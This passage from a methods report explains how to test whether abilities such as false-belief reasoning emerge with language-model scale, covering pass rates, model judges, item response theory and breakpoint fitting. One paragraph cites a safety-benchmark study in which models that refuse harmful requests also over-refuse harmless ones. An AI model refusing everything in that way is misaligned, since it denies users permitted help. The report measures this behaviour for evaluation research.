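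When the template was missing, the final OLMo 3 chat model also often put most of the probability outside the option letters. The letters received at least half of the total probability in only 242 of 397 scenarios, compared with 359 for the base model. With the template, they received at least half in every scenario tested.

No fixed correction works, because the effect depends on how the developer trained the model. The sign reversed for OLMo 3 and for Tulu 3, another of the Allen Institute's post-trained models, but not for Meta's Llama 3.1. This makes it hard to compare base and post-trained models, since a base model has no template and a post-trained one may behave strangely without its template. The safest graph shows models of different sizes at the same training stage and in the same format. Testers should also save the full text that reaches the model, because a template can add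 its own instructions, as OLMo 3's does.

When answer options are lettered, a model may favor "A" regardless of which option it labels, so the tester should vary the order of the options and average the results. Reblitz-Richardson used eight orders per scenario when reading probabilities.

### Pass rates over many samples

Reading the first word of the reply is misleading for a model that normally reasons before answering. When Reblitz-Richardson made OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B choose a letter at once, its choice matched only 69% of the time with the answer it gave when writing freely. Equalizing the amount of reasoning raised the agreement to 77%. For such models, and for closed models whose probabilities are unavailable, testers must collect written answers. Access to probabilities can also be withdrawn, as when OpenAI stopped providing those of arbitrary tokens for one GPT-3.5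 model two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

The simplest continuous score for written answers is the pass rate, the share of samples in which the model answers an item correctly. Ten samples are too few to detect a rare success. A model with a pass rate of 0.1% will fail all ten about 99% of the time. PassUntil, a method that other researchers introduced in 2023, keeps sampling until the model has passed a chosen number of times, and then estimates

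pass rate = number of passes / number of samples

*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling* cites the method for showing that models improve gradually with scale. With ten passes, the typical error is about a third of the estimate, however low the pass rate is. But at a pass rate of 0.1%, getting ten passes takes about 10,000 samples. If a model never passes, the tester has to stop at some point, and no passes in 3,000 samples shows only that the rate is probably below 0.1%.

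PassUntil is most useful for open tasks such as writing a computer program, where a lucky pass is very unlikely. It adds little when a story has two possible locations, because a model that guesses passes half the time. A fixed number of samples is enough for such stories. With 100 samples, the margin of error for one item is about 10 percentage points, though taking more samples per story does not replace testing more stories. The pass rate needs the same control as the log odds, so the tester should compare how often the model answers "basket" in the false-belief story and in its true-belief control.

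The sampling temperature also affects the pass rate. At a temperature of 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures raise the probability of the more likely answer. For example, if a model gives the right answer a 60% probability in a choice between two one-token answers, a temperature of 0.2 raises its pass rate to 88%. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the more likely answer, and the pass rate becomes a threshold score again.

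A majority vote over the samples has the same problem. Reblitz-Richardson took 32 samples per scenario, and on average these agreed closely with the probabilities (44.4% and 43.6% for the rule-breaking option). But under majority voting, the model appeared never to act against its own judgment in the favouritism scenarios Claude had written, and to do so in 38% of those GPT had written. Measured by probabilities, the gap between acting and judging was 0.13 for Claude's scenarios and 0.22 for GPT's. With only 11 scenarios from Claude and 13 from GPT, a few near ties were enough to turn a modest difference into a large one.

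The scoring program can also make an ability appear to change with scale. Small models are more likely to ramble or name both locations, and if the program counts these replies as wrong, the pass rate partly measures how clearly models state their answers. Reblitz-Richardson's program left refusals, hedges and unclear mentions of two options unscored. Testers should report how many replies are left unscored at each model size.

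### Rubrics and edit distance

A rubric assigns points to parts of an answer, and psychologists already score some social tests this way. In the Strange Stories test, people explain why a character said something untrue, and a rater gives two points for a full explanation and one for a partial one. A rubric for the story about John might give one point for "basket", one for noting that John did not see the move, and one for connecting the two.

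A model can earn partial credit without predicting anything, because merely retelling the story includes mentioning that John was away. Longer answers also have more chances to earn points. The points are not equal steps in ability, since moving from one point to two may be much harder than moving from none to one, and each step is still a threshold at which a jump can appear. Reporting each part of the rubric separately helps, as does applying the same rubric to the true-belief control, where an answer that says John missed the move is wrong.

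Edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn an answer into the reference answer, works better for arithmetic than for social answers. If the reference answer is "John will look in the basket", the wrong answer "John will look in the box" differs from it by one word. The right answer "He left the cat in the basket, so he will check there first" differs by ten. As models grow, they may learn to write in the expected style, which reduces the distance even if their predictions are no better. A smooth curve of edit distances on a social test is therefore weak evidence about social ability.

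### Preferences and model judges

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark. In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees answers from two models and picks one. A common statistical model gives each model a strength θ and assumes that

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 2^(θ_B − θ_A))

If A wins 75% of its comparisons with B, A's strength is 1.58 higher than B's, the same value as the log odds in the first worked item. Many simple choices can thus produce a continuous scale.

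That scale has no natural zero, so it cannot show that an ability is absent. If every model misunderstands the story, the comparisons will still rank them, probably by how well they write. Larger models usually write better, so the ranking can look like steady growth in social ability. A tester can give the scale reference points by adding fixed answers to the comparisons, including a plainly written correct one and a fluent wrong one. A model that cannot beat the fluent wrong answer has not shown the ability, even if it ranks above other models.

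Testers often use another language model as the judge, because people are too slow and expensive for thousands of answers. Model judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or answers that resemble their own. On social tests, the judge may also be unable to solve the item itself. GPT-4 scored 0% on Shapira and colleagues' stories about transparent containers, so as a judge without an answer key it would probably have marked wrong answers as right. Giving the judge the correct answer reduces this problem, because it then only has to compare each response with that answer.

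Even a fairly accurate judge can hide the absence of an ability. Suppose it accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. Then

observed score = 0.95 × true score + 0.15 × (1 − true score)

The judge gives a small model that never answers correctly a score of 15%, and a large model with a true score of 80% a score of 79%. If people check a sample of answers, the tester can estimate both error rates and solve the equation for the true score. The sample has to include answers from every model size, because a judge may make different mistakes on clumsy writing than on fluent writing. Reblitz-Richardson compared the program that reads answers with two judges from different companies and found at least 99% agreement on 200 real replies. However, both judges were language models, so they could make the same mistakes.

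## Estimating ability with item response theory

A language model's score on a test depends on both the model and the difficulty of the items. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for tests of people, separates the two by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item. Plotting ability against scale can help show whether a leap in accuracy came from the models or from the choice of items. But IRT requires answers from many models, and false-belief tests can easily violate its assumptions.

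### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest version of IRT, the one-parameter or Rasch version, assumes that

P(correct) = logistic(θ − *b*)

where θ is the language model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination *a* for each item:

P(correct) = logistic(*a*(θ − *b*))

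An item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Its discrimination determines how quickly that chance changes with ability near that point, so an item with a discrimination of zero provides no information about ability.

The table shows the expected accuracy of five models whose abilities are one unit apart. Every item has a discrimination of 2, and only the difficulties differ between columns.

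| Ability | All items at 0 | Items at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 | Items at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Ability grows at the same steady rate in all three columns. This growth looks like a jump from failure to success on the test whose items share one difficulty, and like a gentle slope on the test with the widest spread of difficulties. Items from a single template tend to produce jumps because they are similar in difficulty.

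Both formulas let the chance of success fall to zero, although guessing between two options succeeds half the time. A three-parameter version adds a floor *c*:

P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × logistic(*a*(θ − *b*))

With *c* = 0.5, the first column becomes 0.51, 0.56, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.99. A floor of 0.5 doesn't suit false-belief items well, because a model that always names the object's real location scores near 0% on them rather than 50%.

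### From answers to a curve

A study of scale can use IRT in four steps:

1. Calibrate the items. Collect the answers of many models to every item, and find the difficulties and discriminations that make those answers most probable.
2. Fix the scale. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no predicted probability, and neither does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. Researchers therefore choose a zero and a unit, usually by giving the calibration models a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
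3. Estimate the ability of each checkpoint. Keep the item values fixed and find the ability that makes the checkpoint's answers most probable.
4. Plot the abilities, with their standard errors, against parameters, tokens or computation.

For step 3, suppose a checkpoint correctly answers items with difficulties of −1 and 0 but fails one with a difficulty of 1, and all three items have a discrimination of 2. Its estimated ability is about 0.55, because the expected number of correct answers at that ability is 2, which matches its score. A checkpoint that gets every item right or every item wrong has no finite estimate unless the researcher adds a prior, which is an assumption about which abilities are plausible.

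Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, proves that in the one-parameter version the number of correct answers contains all the information the answers give about ability. If every checkpoint answers the same items, estimated ability will therefore rise, fall or stay flat exactly where accuracy does, and only the distances between checkpoints will differ. In the two-parameter version, each correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so two models with the same accuracy can have different estimated abilities.

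The standard error depends on how well the items match the model. Each item contributes an amount of information equal to

*a*² × P(correct) × (1 − P(correct))

and the standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. With 40 items that all have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, the standard error is 0.16 for a model with an ability of 0, but 0.6 for one with an ability of −2. Spreading the same 40 items evenly over the five difficulties in the last column gives standard errors between 0.33 and 0.38 for all five models. A test that is too hard for every small model cannot show whether those models lack an ability entirely or are approaching it, so a test of an absence claim needs some very easy items.

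### Matching the items to the checkpoint

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this principle to follow models through training. They calibrated the items of six benchmarks on 102 base models from a public leaderboard, fitting the two-parameter version to each benchmark separately. They tested between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six training runs: two Pythia models, the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 1 and OLMo 2, Amber and K2. This gave 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark. For each combination, their program repeatedly chose the most informative item at the current ability estimate, so early checkpoints got easy items and later ones got harder items.

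The researchers measured validity by checking how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same capability. They measured variance as the total up-and-down movement of a training curve relative to its net change. The table gives results for 50 items per benchmark, and lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Error in predicted rank | Movement relative to net change |
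|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random items | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| IRT ability from random items | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| IRT ability from chosen items | 8.8 | 6.5 |

IRT accounts for most of the gain in validity, but the drop in variance comes mainly from choosing the items. With 500 random items, IRT ability estimates fluctuated slightly more than accuracy (10.9 against 10.2), so a researcher who applies IRT to a fixed test should not expect smoother curves.

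OLMo 2's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, did not rise consistently during the last 30% of training, but its estimated ability kept growing. Accuracy can thus plateau because the test has too few items of the right difficulty.

If the program chose items individually, it might give one checkpoint mostly false-belief stories and another mostly true-belief controls, which would undo the counterbalancing. Choosing whole scenarios, with all their versions, would be safer.

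### Using probabilities as answers

IRT normally takes answers that are right or wrong, so it begins with the threshold score that hides gradual change. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, accept probabilities as well. Their response is the correct option's share of the probability given to all options. If *p* is the probability of success in the two-parameter formula and *q* is the response, each answer adds

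−*q* × log *p* − (1 − *q*) × log(1 − *p*)

to a total that the program minimizes. A right answer has a *q* of 1 and a wrong one a *q* of 0, while a share of 0.75 counts as three quarters of a right answer. This puts models whose developers reveal no probabilities on the same scale as open models.

In simulations, probabilities made the item estimates more precise. Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers helped slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. When a sample already had probabilities, adding right-or-wrong answers initially made the item estimates worse, because the method gives the noisier data equal weight.

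The method assumes that right-or-wrong answers and probabilities have the same average for a given ability, but real data violated this assumption. Takayama and Shimizu combined two public sets of results on the exam benchmark MMLU, covering 6,544 models in all. For the 22 models in both sets, the right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates than the probabilities did. Much of the gap in average scores disappeared when they counted the most probable option as the model's answer. For example, a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question averages 0.6 when scored by probability, but 1 when its most probable option is marked right or wrong.

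Mixing the two kinds of answer could therefore create a false jump in a study of scale. If a researcher scores small open models by probability and large closed models by their written answers, estimated ability will rise where the scoring changes. Researchers can check for this by scoring some models both ways and comparing the ability estimates, as with the 22 shared models.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, also fit IRT to probabilities, and they relate ability directly to training computation. The paper shares two authors with the mirage paper. Its data come from 6,612 checkpoints of models with 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of text. The researchers calibrated 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks on five of the mixtures, then estimated the abilities of the other models from only 50 questions per benchmark.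 On all ten benchmarks, the ability of the finished models rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computation:

θ ≈ *k* × log(computation) + *m*

where *k* and *m* are constants for a given training mixture and benchmark. To predict a benchmark score, the researchers put this ability into the two-parameter formula for each question and average the results. Any bend or jump in the predicted score then has to come from the questions, as in the first table of this section.

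One of the ten benchmarks is SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. On this benchmark and three others, IRT with probabilities was the most reliable way to predict from smaller models which of two training mixtures would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. On three benchmarks the method yielded no useful trend, which Truong and colleagues attribute to questions that are too similar in difficulty and discrimination.

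The SocialIQA result seems to be the closest published evidence on this subject. No study appears to have fitted IRT to false-belief tests, or to any other set of social-cognitive tests, across model sizes or checkpoints. The result is weak evidence about theory of mind, because the benchmark has no equivalent of true-belief controls and the models are small. Truong and colleagues also used the probability of the correct answer alone, adjusted for its length but not compared with the wrong answers. This probability can rise when a model merely learns what kind of answer to expect. But they report a similar straight line when answers are scored right or wrong, so such learning is less likely to be the whole explanation.

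Truong and colleagues also used abilities estimated from the easier half of a benchmark to predict how scores on the harder half would grow. This is evidence against the claim that such growth is unpredictable, but only where the difficulty of the harder questions is already known from other models' answers. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no calibration model has solved all get essentially the same maximum difficulty. IRT therefore can't forecast when a model will first solve them.

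### Partial credit

The graded response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969, extends IRT to answers that earn points under a rubric. It gives each item one difficulty for each step between scores:

P(at least *k* points) = logistic(*a*(θ − *b*ₖ))

The probability of getting exactly one point is the probability of getting at least one point minus the probability of getting two points. The table uses a discrimination of 2 and difficulties of −1 for the first point and 1 for the second.

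| Ability | No points | One point | Two points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.48 |

The two steps don't have to be equally hard, because the graded model estimates each one's difficulty from the data. If the second point is much harder to earn than the first, the average score may level off at a score of 1 while ability keeps growing. But the model can't correct a rubric that gives points just for retelling the story.

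### When one ability is not enough

All the formulas so far assume that a single ability explains the answers to every item. If larger models do better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief controls, a single ability with positive discriminations cannot describe both, because it predicts that scores on all items rise together. Many programs allow only positive discriminations, including those of Hofmann and colleagues and of Takayama and Shimizu. Such a program will tend to give one group of items discriminations near zero and estimate the ability almost entirely from the other group, without warning the user.

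Something similar happened when Hofmann and colleagues estimated a single ability across all six benchmarks. Amber's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell during training, but its estimated ability on that benchmark rose because the program gave more weight to the questions that followed the general upward trend.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated a separate ability for each of eight safety benchmarks and analysed the correlations across 134 models. Abilities on two tests of refusing harmful requests correlated at 0.89 with each other but at about −0.7 with ability on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses everything does well on the first two tests and badly on the third, much as a model that always names the first location passes the false-belief stories and fails the controls.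 One factor explained only 47% of the variance in the abilities, while three explained 77%.

A tester can check for this problem with the same method, by estimating ability separately on false-belief and true-belief items and correlating the two estimates across models. Another warning sign is an item that correlates negatively with the rest of the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter describes a study that used such signs to find faulty questions in nine benchmarks. Experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. In a false-belief test, if nearly all the suspicious items are true-belief controls, the likely cause is a second dimension rather than bad items.

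Two sets of items can be strongly correlated even if they measure different abilities. In Truong and colleagues' data, abilities on most of the ten benchmarks were strongly correlated, probably in part because the larger models were better at nearly everything. Before concluding that two sets of items measure the same ability, a tester should check whether they still correlate among models of similar size and training.

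For false-belief items, the simplest alternative to a single ability is to record which location the model names instead of whether it is right:

log odds of the first location = bias + sensitivity × *k* + item effect

Here *k* is ½ for a false-belief story and −½ for its control. Each model has a bias, which is its general preference for the first location, and a sensitivity, which is the difference in log odds between matched stories from the previous section. The next table applies the formula to four imaginary models, using natural logarithms and leaving out the item effect.

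| Model | False-belief accuracy | True-belief accuracy | Average | Bias | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 80% | 50% | −1.39 | 0 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Large | 80% | 20% | 50% | 1.39 | 0 |
| Very large | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 2.77 |

False-belief accuracy rises from 20% in the small model to 80% in the large one, but the two models differ only in bias. A one-parameter analysis of all the items would give the first three models the same ability, which is correct for sensitivity but hides their opposite biases. If a model's preference for the first location depends on whether the sentence uses "thinks" or "looks for", the formula needs a separate bias term for each verb.

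Hofmann and colleagues also modeled each benchmark with two to five abilities, but this did not consistently improve the fit. Extra dimensions are easier to justify when the test's design specifies them in advance, as it does here for bias and sensitivity, than when a program has to find them.

### Related items, changed items and too few models

IRT also assumes local independence, which means that once we know a model's ability, its answer to one item doesn't help predict its answer to another. Versions of the same scenario violate this assumption, so the usual standard errors are too small for a set like the 192 passages that Trott and colleagues wrote. The tester can combine the versions of a scenario within each condition into a single graded item, scored by the number of correct answers, or give each combination of model and scenario its own random effect. The tester can then check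 whether the remaining errors on related items correlate.

Comparing base and post-trained models on one scale requires each item to have the same difficulty and discrimination for both groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tests the equivalent assumption for translations of a benchmark, and its method can be used here. A tester would estimate item difficulties separately for base and post-trained models, then align the two scales using the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks are most stable. If the difficulty of any other item still differs clearly between the groups, models respond to that item differently after post-training, beyond any general change in ability. If most of these items end with "thinks", for example, post-training has probably changed how models respond to that word.

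If post-training makes every item easier by the same amount, perhaps because models understand the format better, this check misses it. The anchors shift with the other items, so the change looks like a gain in ability. Separate graphs for base and post-trained models avoid the problem. Hofmann and colleagues left post-trained models out of their calibration.

The main practical obstacle is probably a shortage of models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there are few models or when the models' abilities are not normally distributed. A study of scale may well have both problems, because a few model families often form separate clusters of ability.

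Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that discrimination estimates can be unstable even with more than 100 models. They split their models into two halves, took the 25 items with the highest discriminations in one half and re-estimated those items' discriminations in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding priors that pull extreme values towards the middle raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

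Priors on discrimination matter especially when testing for emergence. If every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite, and only the prior keeps the estimate finite. The estimated steepness then depends partly on the researcher's choice of prior. Researchers who use high discriminations as evidence of a sharp change should therefore report results for several priors.

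In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in item estimates shrank with the square root of the number of models. Trott and colleagues tested their passages on 41 models, so halving the error would take about 164. Asking the same model again doesn't add a respondent, and neighbouring checkpoints from one training run add little information. With a few dozen models, the one-parameter version with a prior is a more realistic choice, preferably with probabilities as answers. Truong and colleagues recovered difficulties almost perfectly from two simulated models this way, but their simulated probabilities followed the formula with hardly any noise, and real probabilities will be noisier. Free software, such as the package described in R-universe's *Monte Carlo Simulation-Based Sample-Size Planning for Item Response Theory*, can estimate in advance how many language models are needed to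 fit one-parameter, two-parameter and graded models.

### The ability scale has no natural unit

A model with an ability of 2 is not twice as able as one with an ability of 1, and it isn't obvious that the step from 0 to 1 equals the step from 1 to 2. Unlike length, ability has no natural zero, and we can't combine two abilities the way we can lay two rods end to end.

The shape of an ability curve depends on the scale used to report ability. If a researcher reports e^θ instead of θ and changes the formula to match, every predicted probability stays the same, but evenly spaced abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 become 0.14, 0.37, 1, 2.7 and 7.4, which look like a sudden take-off. Choosing between standard formulas also bends the curve, though less sharply. Some versions of IRT use the cumulative normal distribution instead of the logistic function. Success rates of 0.25%, 1.8%, 12% and 50% on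 an item are separated by equal steps of 2 on the logistic scale, but by growing steps of 0.71, 0.92 and 1.18 on the normal scale.

The straight lines that Truong and colleagues found are thus partly a result of using the logistic function. If the items and their weights stay the same, switching to another increasing scale doesn't affect whether estimated ability rises or stays flat. It can affect whether growth speeds up or slows down, so a tester who reports such a change should repeat the analysis with another formula.

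Stanford AIMS Lab describes a way to test whether equal steps on an ability scale have any meaning. A tester can ask a language model the same question many times and measure its pass rate, which isn't possible with people because they remember the question. The tester then fits a single increasing curve of any shape, assuming only that success depends on ability minus difficulty. If the remaining errors are no larger than sampling error, the data support a scale with equal steps. If the fit requires different discriminations for different items, the data don't support such a scale, because a one-unit difference in ability has a larger effect on some items than on others. Even when the data pass the test, using subtraction is still a convention, because ability divided by difficulty would fit equally well with a curve of a different shape.

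Another approach takes the unit from the items. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) uses bits, a unit from information theory. Its items are generated sequences whose difficulty the researchers can predict before any person or machine has solved them. Social items have no comparable measure. A tester could count levels of nested belief, but there is no reason to assume that the step from two levels to three is as large as the step from one to two.

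## Deciding whether a curve contains a jump

A few noisy scores can fit a slope and a step equally well, so looking at the graph isn't enough to tell whether there is a jump. It is better to write down beforehand which curves to compare and what result would decide between them, then fit the curves and check how well each predicts the scores of model sizes or checkpoints left out of the fit.

The four claims behind the word "emerged" need different comparisons.

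| Claim | What to compare | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | A flat line and a rising one | The slope is clearly above zero among models that differ only in scale |
| Absence | The small models' scores and chance | The margin of error rules out even the weakest ability that would matter, and the large models pass both the stories and the controls |
| Sharpness | A smooth curve and one with a step or breakpoint | The breakpoint curve predicts left-out sizes better, and the rise fits within a range of scale chosen beforehand |
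| Unpredictability | Forecasts from small models and the large model's score | Several reasonable forecasts miss by more than their margins of error |

A short test can miss a weak ability, so claiming that a model lacks an ability also requires enough items. If a model scores 50% on two-option items, which is chance level, you need about 100 independent items to rule out a true accuracy of 60%.

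### Fitting a slope and a step

Suppose that eight models, each twice the size of the one before, score 50, 52, 49, 51, 79, 81, 80 and 82% on 192 independent items. A straight line has two free numbers, its height and its slope. A step has three, the levels before and after it and its position. Extra free numbers nearly always improve the fit, so the comparison needs a penalty for them. A common choice is the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), where lower is better:

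AICc = misfit + 2*k* + 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of model sizes and *k* is the number of free parameters. The misfit is the sum of the squared errors, each divided by the square of the score's standard error (0.036 in this example).

| Curve | Free numbers | Misfit | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 30.1 | 36.5 |
| Step | 3 | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| Very steep S-shaped curve that starts at 50% | 3 | 0.8 | 12.8 |

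The step fits far better than the line, but the S-shaped curve fits as well as the step. No data can show that a change is instantaneous, because a steep enough smooth curve would fit equally well. The data can only limit how wide the change is. Here, the scores are compatible even with an S-shaped curve that takes a threefold increase in model size to complete the middle 80% of its rise. Anyone claiming that a change is sharp should therefore specify a maximum width in advance, such as most of the rise occurring within one doubling of model size.

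With four model sizes, as in OLMo 2, the formula for a step divides by zero. Having so few sizes is a real problem, because a curve with three free parameters can closely fit many sets of four scores.

Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, give a good example of setting criteria before looking at the results. They trained small models on eight amounts of text, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words, and tested whether loss followed a power law. They required the power law's AICc to be at least 2 points below that of a simpler log-linear curve. The power law also had to predict the loss to within two standard deviations for at least seven of the eight sizes when fitted to the others. Their results show why explained variance is weak evidence about a curve's shape. For the smaller model trained on recorded family speech, the power law explained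 96.5% of the variance, but its AICc was 71.9, against 58.5 for the simpler curve, and in typical checks it predicted the loss for at most two of the left-out sizes.

Leaving out single checkpoints is too easy a test, because a checkpoint's neighbours share nearly all of its training. Leaving out a block of checkpoints or a whole run is better.

### Programs that search for a breakpoint

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) locates a transition by fitting two connected straight lines and taking the point where they meet. This is a reasonable way to estimate when a change happened, but it doesn't show that there was one, because the best-fitting pair of lines always meets somewhere.

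Different methods can also place a change at very different training steps. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a model for 30,800 steps and tracked how strongly it preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. For one type of determiner-noun agreement, one algorithm placed the change at step 20,000 and another at step 6,850. For causative verbs, the estimates were 30,000 and 8,200.

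The algorithm behind the later dates splits the checkpoints into an earlier and a later group at every possible point, then picks the split with the largest difference between the group averages. If a score rises by the same amount at every checkpoint, that difference is the same for every split, so the date depends only on noise. Noise affects the difference most when one group is very small, which may be why many of the algorithm's estimates lie near the beginning or end of training.

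### Forecasting from smaller models

To test whether a change was predictable, the tester leaves out the largest models and forecasts their scores from the rest. Curve fitting can miss a change that lies well beyond the fitted data. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) introduced a formula that joins several power laws with smooth breaks. In a noise-free simulation of four-digit addition, the researchers could extrapolate past a break only if they included runs with at least 415 training examples, very close to the break. Fitting this formula also takes at least five model sizes. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which reports a failed prediction of gradual improvement in emotional calibration, had only three sizes in its main model family and fitted straight lines instead.

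The result can also depend on the cut-off between small and large models. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* tried several cut-offs. Most forecasts kept their shape, but one for the exam benchmark MMLU did not, and the forecasts for a set of Persian questions were too flat at all three cut-offs. Reporting results for several cut-offs guards against choosing only the one that supports the claim.

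Other methods may succeed where extrapolation fails. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one in which researchers fine-tune small models on the task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models. From the size of this shift, they can predict whether ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computation will have the ability.

### The BIG-Bench emergence score

The creators of BIG-Bench proposed a single number for spotting emergence, which Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen the benchmark's results:

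emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared step)

A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. The result is negative if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest score does. One large step among many small ones is meant to produce a high value.

The emergence score is flawed because it also grows with the number of points. If *N* scores lie on a straight line with steps of size *s*, the range is (*N* − 1)*s* and the denominator is *s*, so the emergence score is *N* − 1.

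| Scores | Emergence score |
|---|---|
| Straight line, 4 sizes | 3 |
| Straight line, 50 checkpoints | 49 |
| Flat line with random noise, 50 checkpoints | About 5 or −5 |
| 50%, 52%, 51%, 90% | 20 |
| 50%, 55%, 51%, 90% | 8 |

A steady rise over fifty checkpoints therefore gets a much higher value than a jump of 39 points among four model sizes. The last two rows differ by only three points in one test score, well within the noise of most tests, yet the value falls by more than half. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a high value only suggests emergence.

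BIG-Bench has a companion measure, linearity, which uses the mean squared step instead of the median. Dividing the emergence score by linearity removes the effect of the number of points. The ratio is 1 for a straight line of any length, about 1.5 for pure noise and 11 for the jump from 51% to 90% in the fourth row. It is useful for finding curves that should be tested properly, but it has no margin of error and can't replace a proper test.

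### The smallest difference a test can show

For *n* independent items and an accuracy of *p*, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.036 for 192 independent items and 0.072 for 48, giving 95% margins of error of about 7 and 14 percentage points. Versions of the same scenario are related, so 192 passages may provide only as much information as about 48 independent items.

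*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct the standard error for related items without assuming how strongly they are correlated. For every pair of items from the same scenario, the tester multiplies the two items' deviations from the overall mean. The tester then sums these products, counting each pair twice, and divides by *n*². Adding the result to the square of the ordinary standard error gives the square of the corrected one. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and only 1.1 times as large on another reading test.

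Comparing two models item by item on the same items measures the difference between them more precisely than comparing two separate percentages. If each model's score has a standard error of 0.036, the standard error of the difference is 0.051 when their item scores are uncorrelated and 0.036 when they correlate at 0.5.

Scoring each item by the model's probability of answering correctly, instead of by one sampled answer, also reduces the variance of the average score. In Miller's example, where these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, it cuts the variance by two thirds, as much as tripling the number of items would. Setting the temperature to 0 also removes the randomness of sampling, but in this example it leaves the total variance unchanged, because the variance between items grows by as much as the sampling variance falls.

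The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates standard errors for related items and the number of items needed to detect a given gap. By the usual formula, a study needs about 385 independent items per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, and about 90 for a rise from 50% to 70%.

### How many sizes and items it takes

It is easier to detect that scores rose than to tell whether they rose steadily or in a jump. If the true accuracies of four models are 50, 50, 90 and 90%, the best-fitting straight line runs through 46, 62, 78 and 94%. The line is at most 12 points from the true values, which is less than the margin of error with 48 items, so a test of that length can fail to distinguish a 40-point jump from a steady rise.

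The table shows how many independent items per model are needed to reject the straight line 80% of the time. The calculation places a step between the two middle model sizes and uses the standard error at 50% accuracy throughout.

| Number of sizes | Items for a step of 20 points | Items for a step of 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 75 |
| 6 | 220 | 55 |
| 8 | 180 | 45 |
| 12 | 140 | 35 |

If versions of the same scenario correlate at 0.2, the requirement in the first row rises from 300 items to about 1,200 (75 scenarios with 16 versions each). Chance differences between training runs also increase the number of items needed. If those differences have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 40-point step among four sizes takes about 300 items instead of 75. With that much variation and one run per size, no number of items is enough to detect a 20-point step.

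Rejecting the line doesn't show that the curve contains a narrow step, because the gap between neighbouring model sizes limits how precisely the step's width can be measured. OLMo 2 has no models between 1 and 7 billion parameters, so a rise there could be sudden or spread over the whole range. Testing for a change within one doubling between 1 and 32 billion parameters would take six sizes, each double the last.

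Some apparent jumps disappeared when researchers added data points. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that a steep but smooth S-shaped curve can look like a jump when only five models cover several orders of magnitude in scale. With many more models, four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) added checkpoints instead, and found that tasks whose scores jumped from one finished model to the next improved continuously during training, though with large fluctuations.

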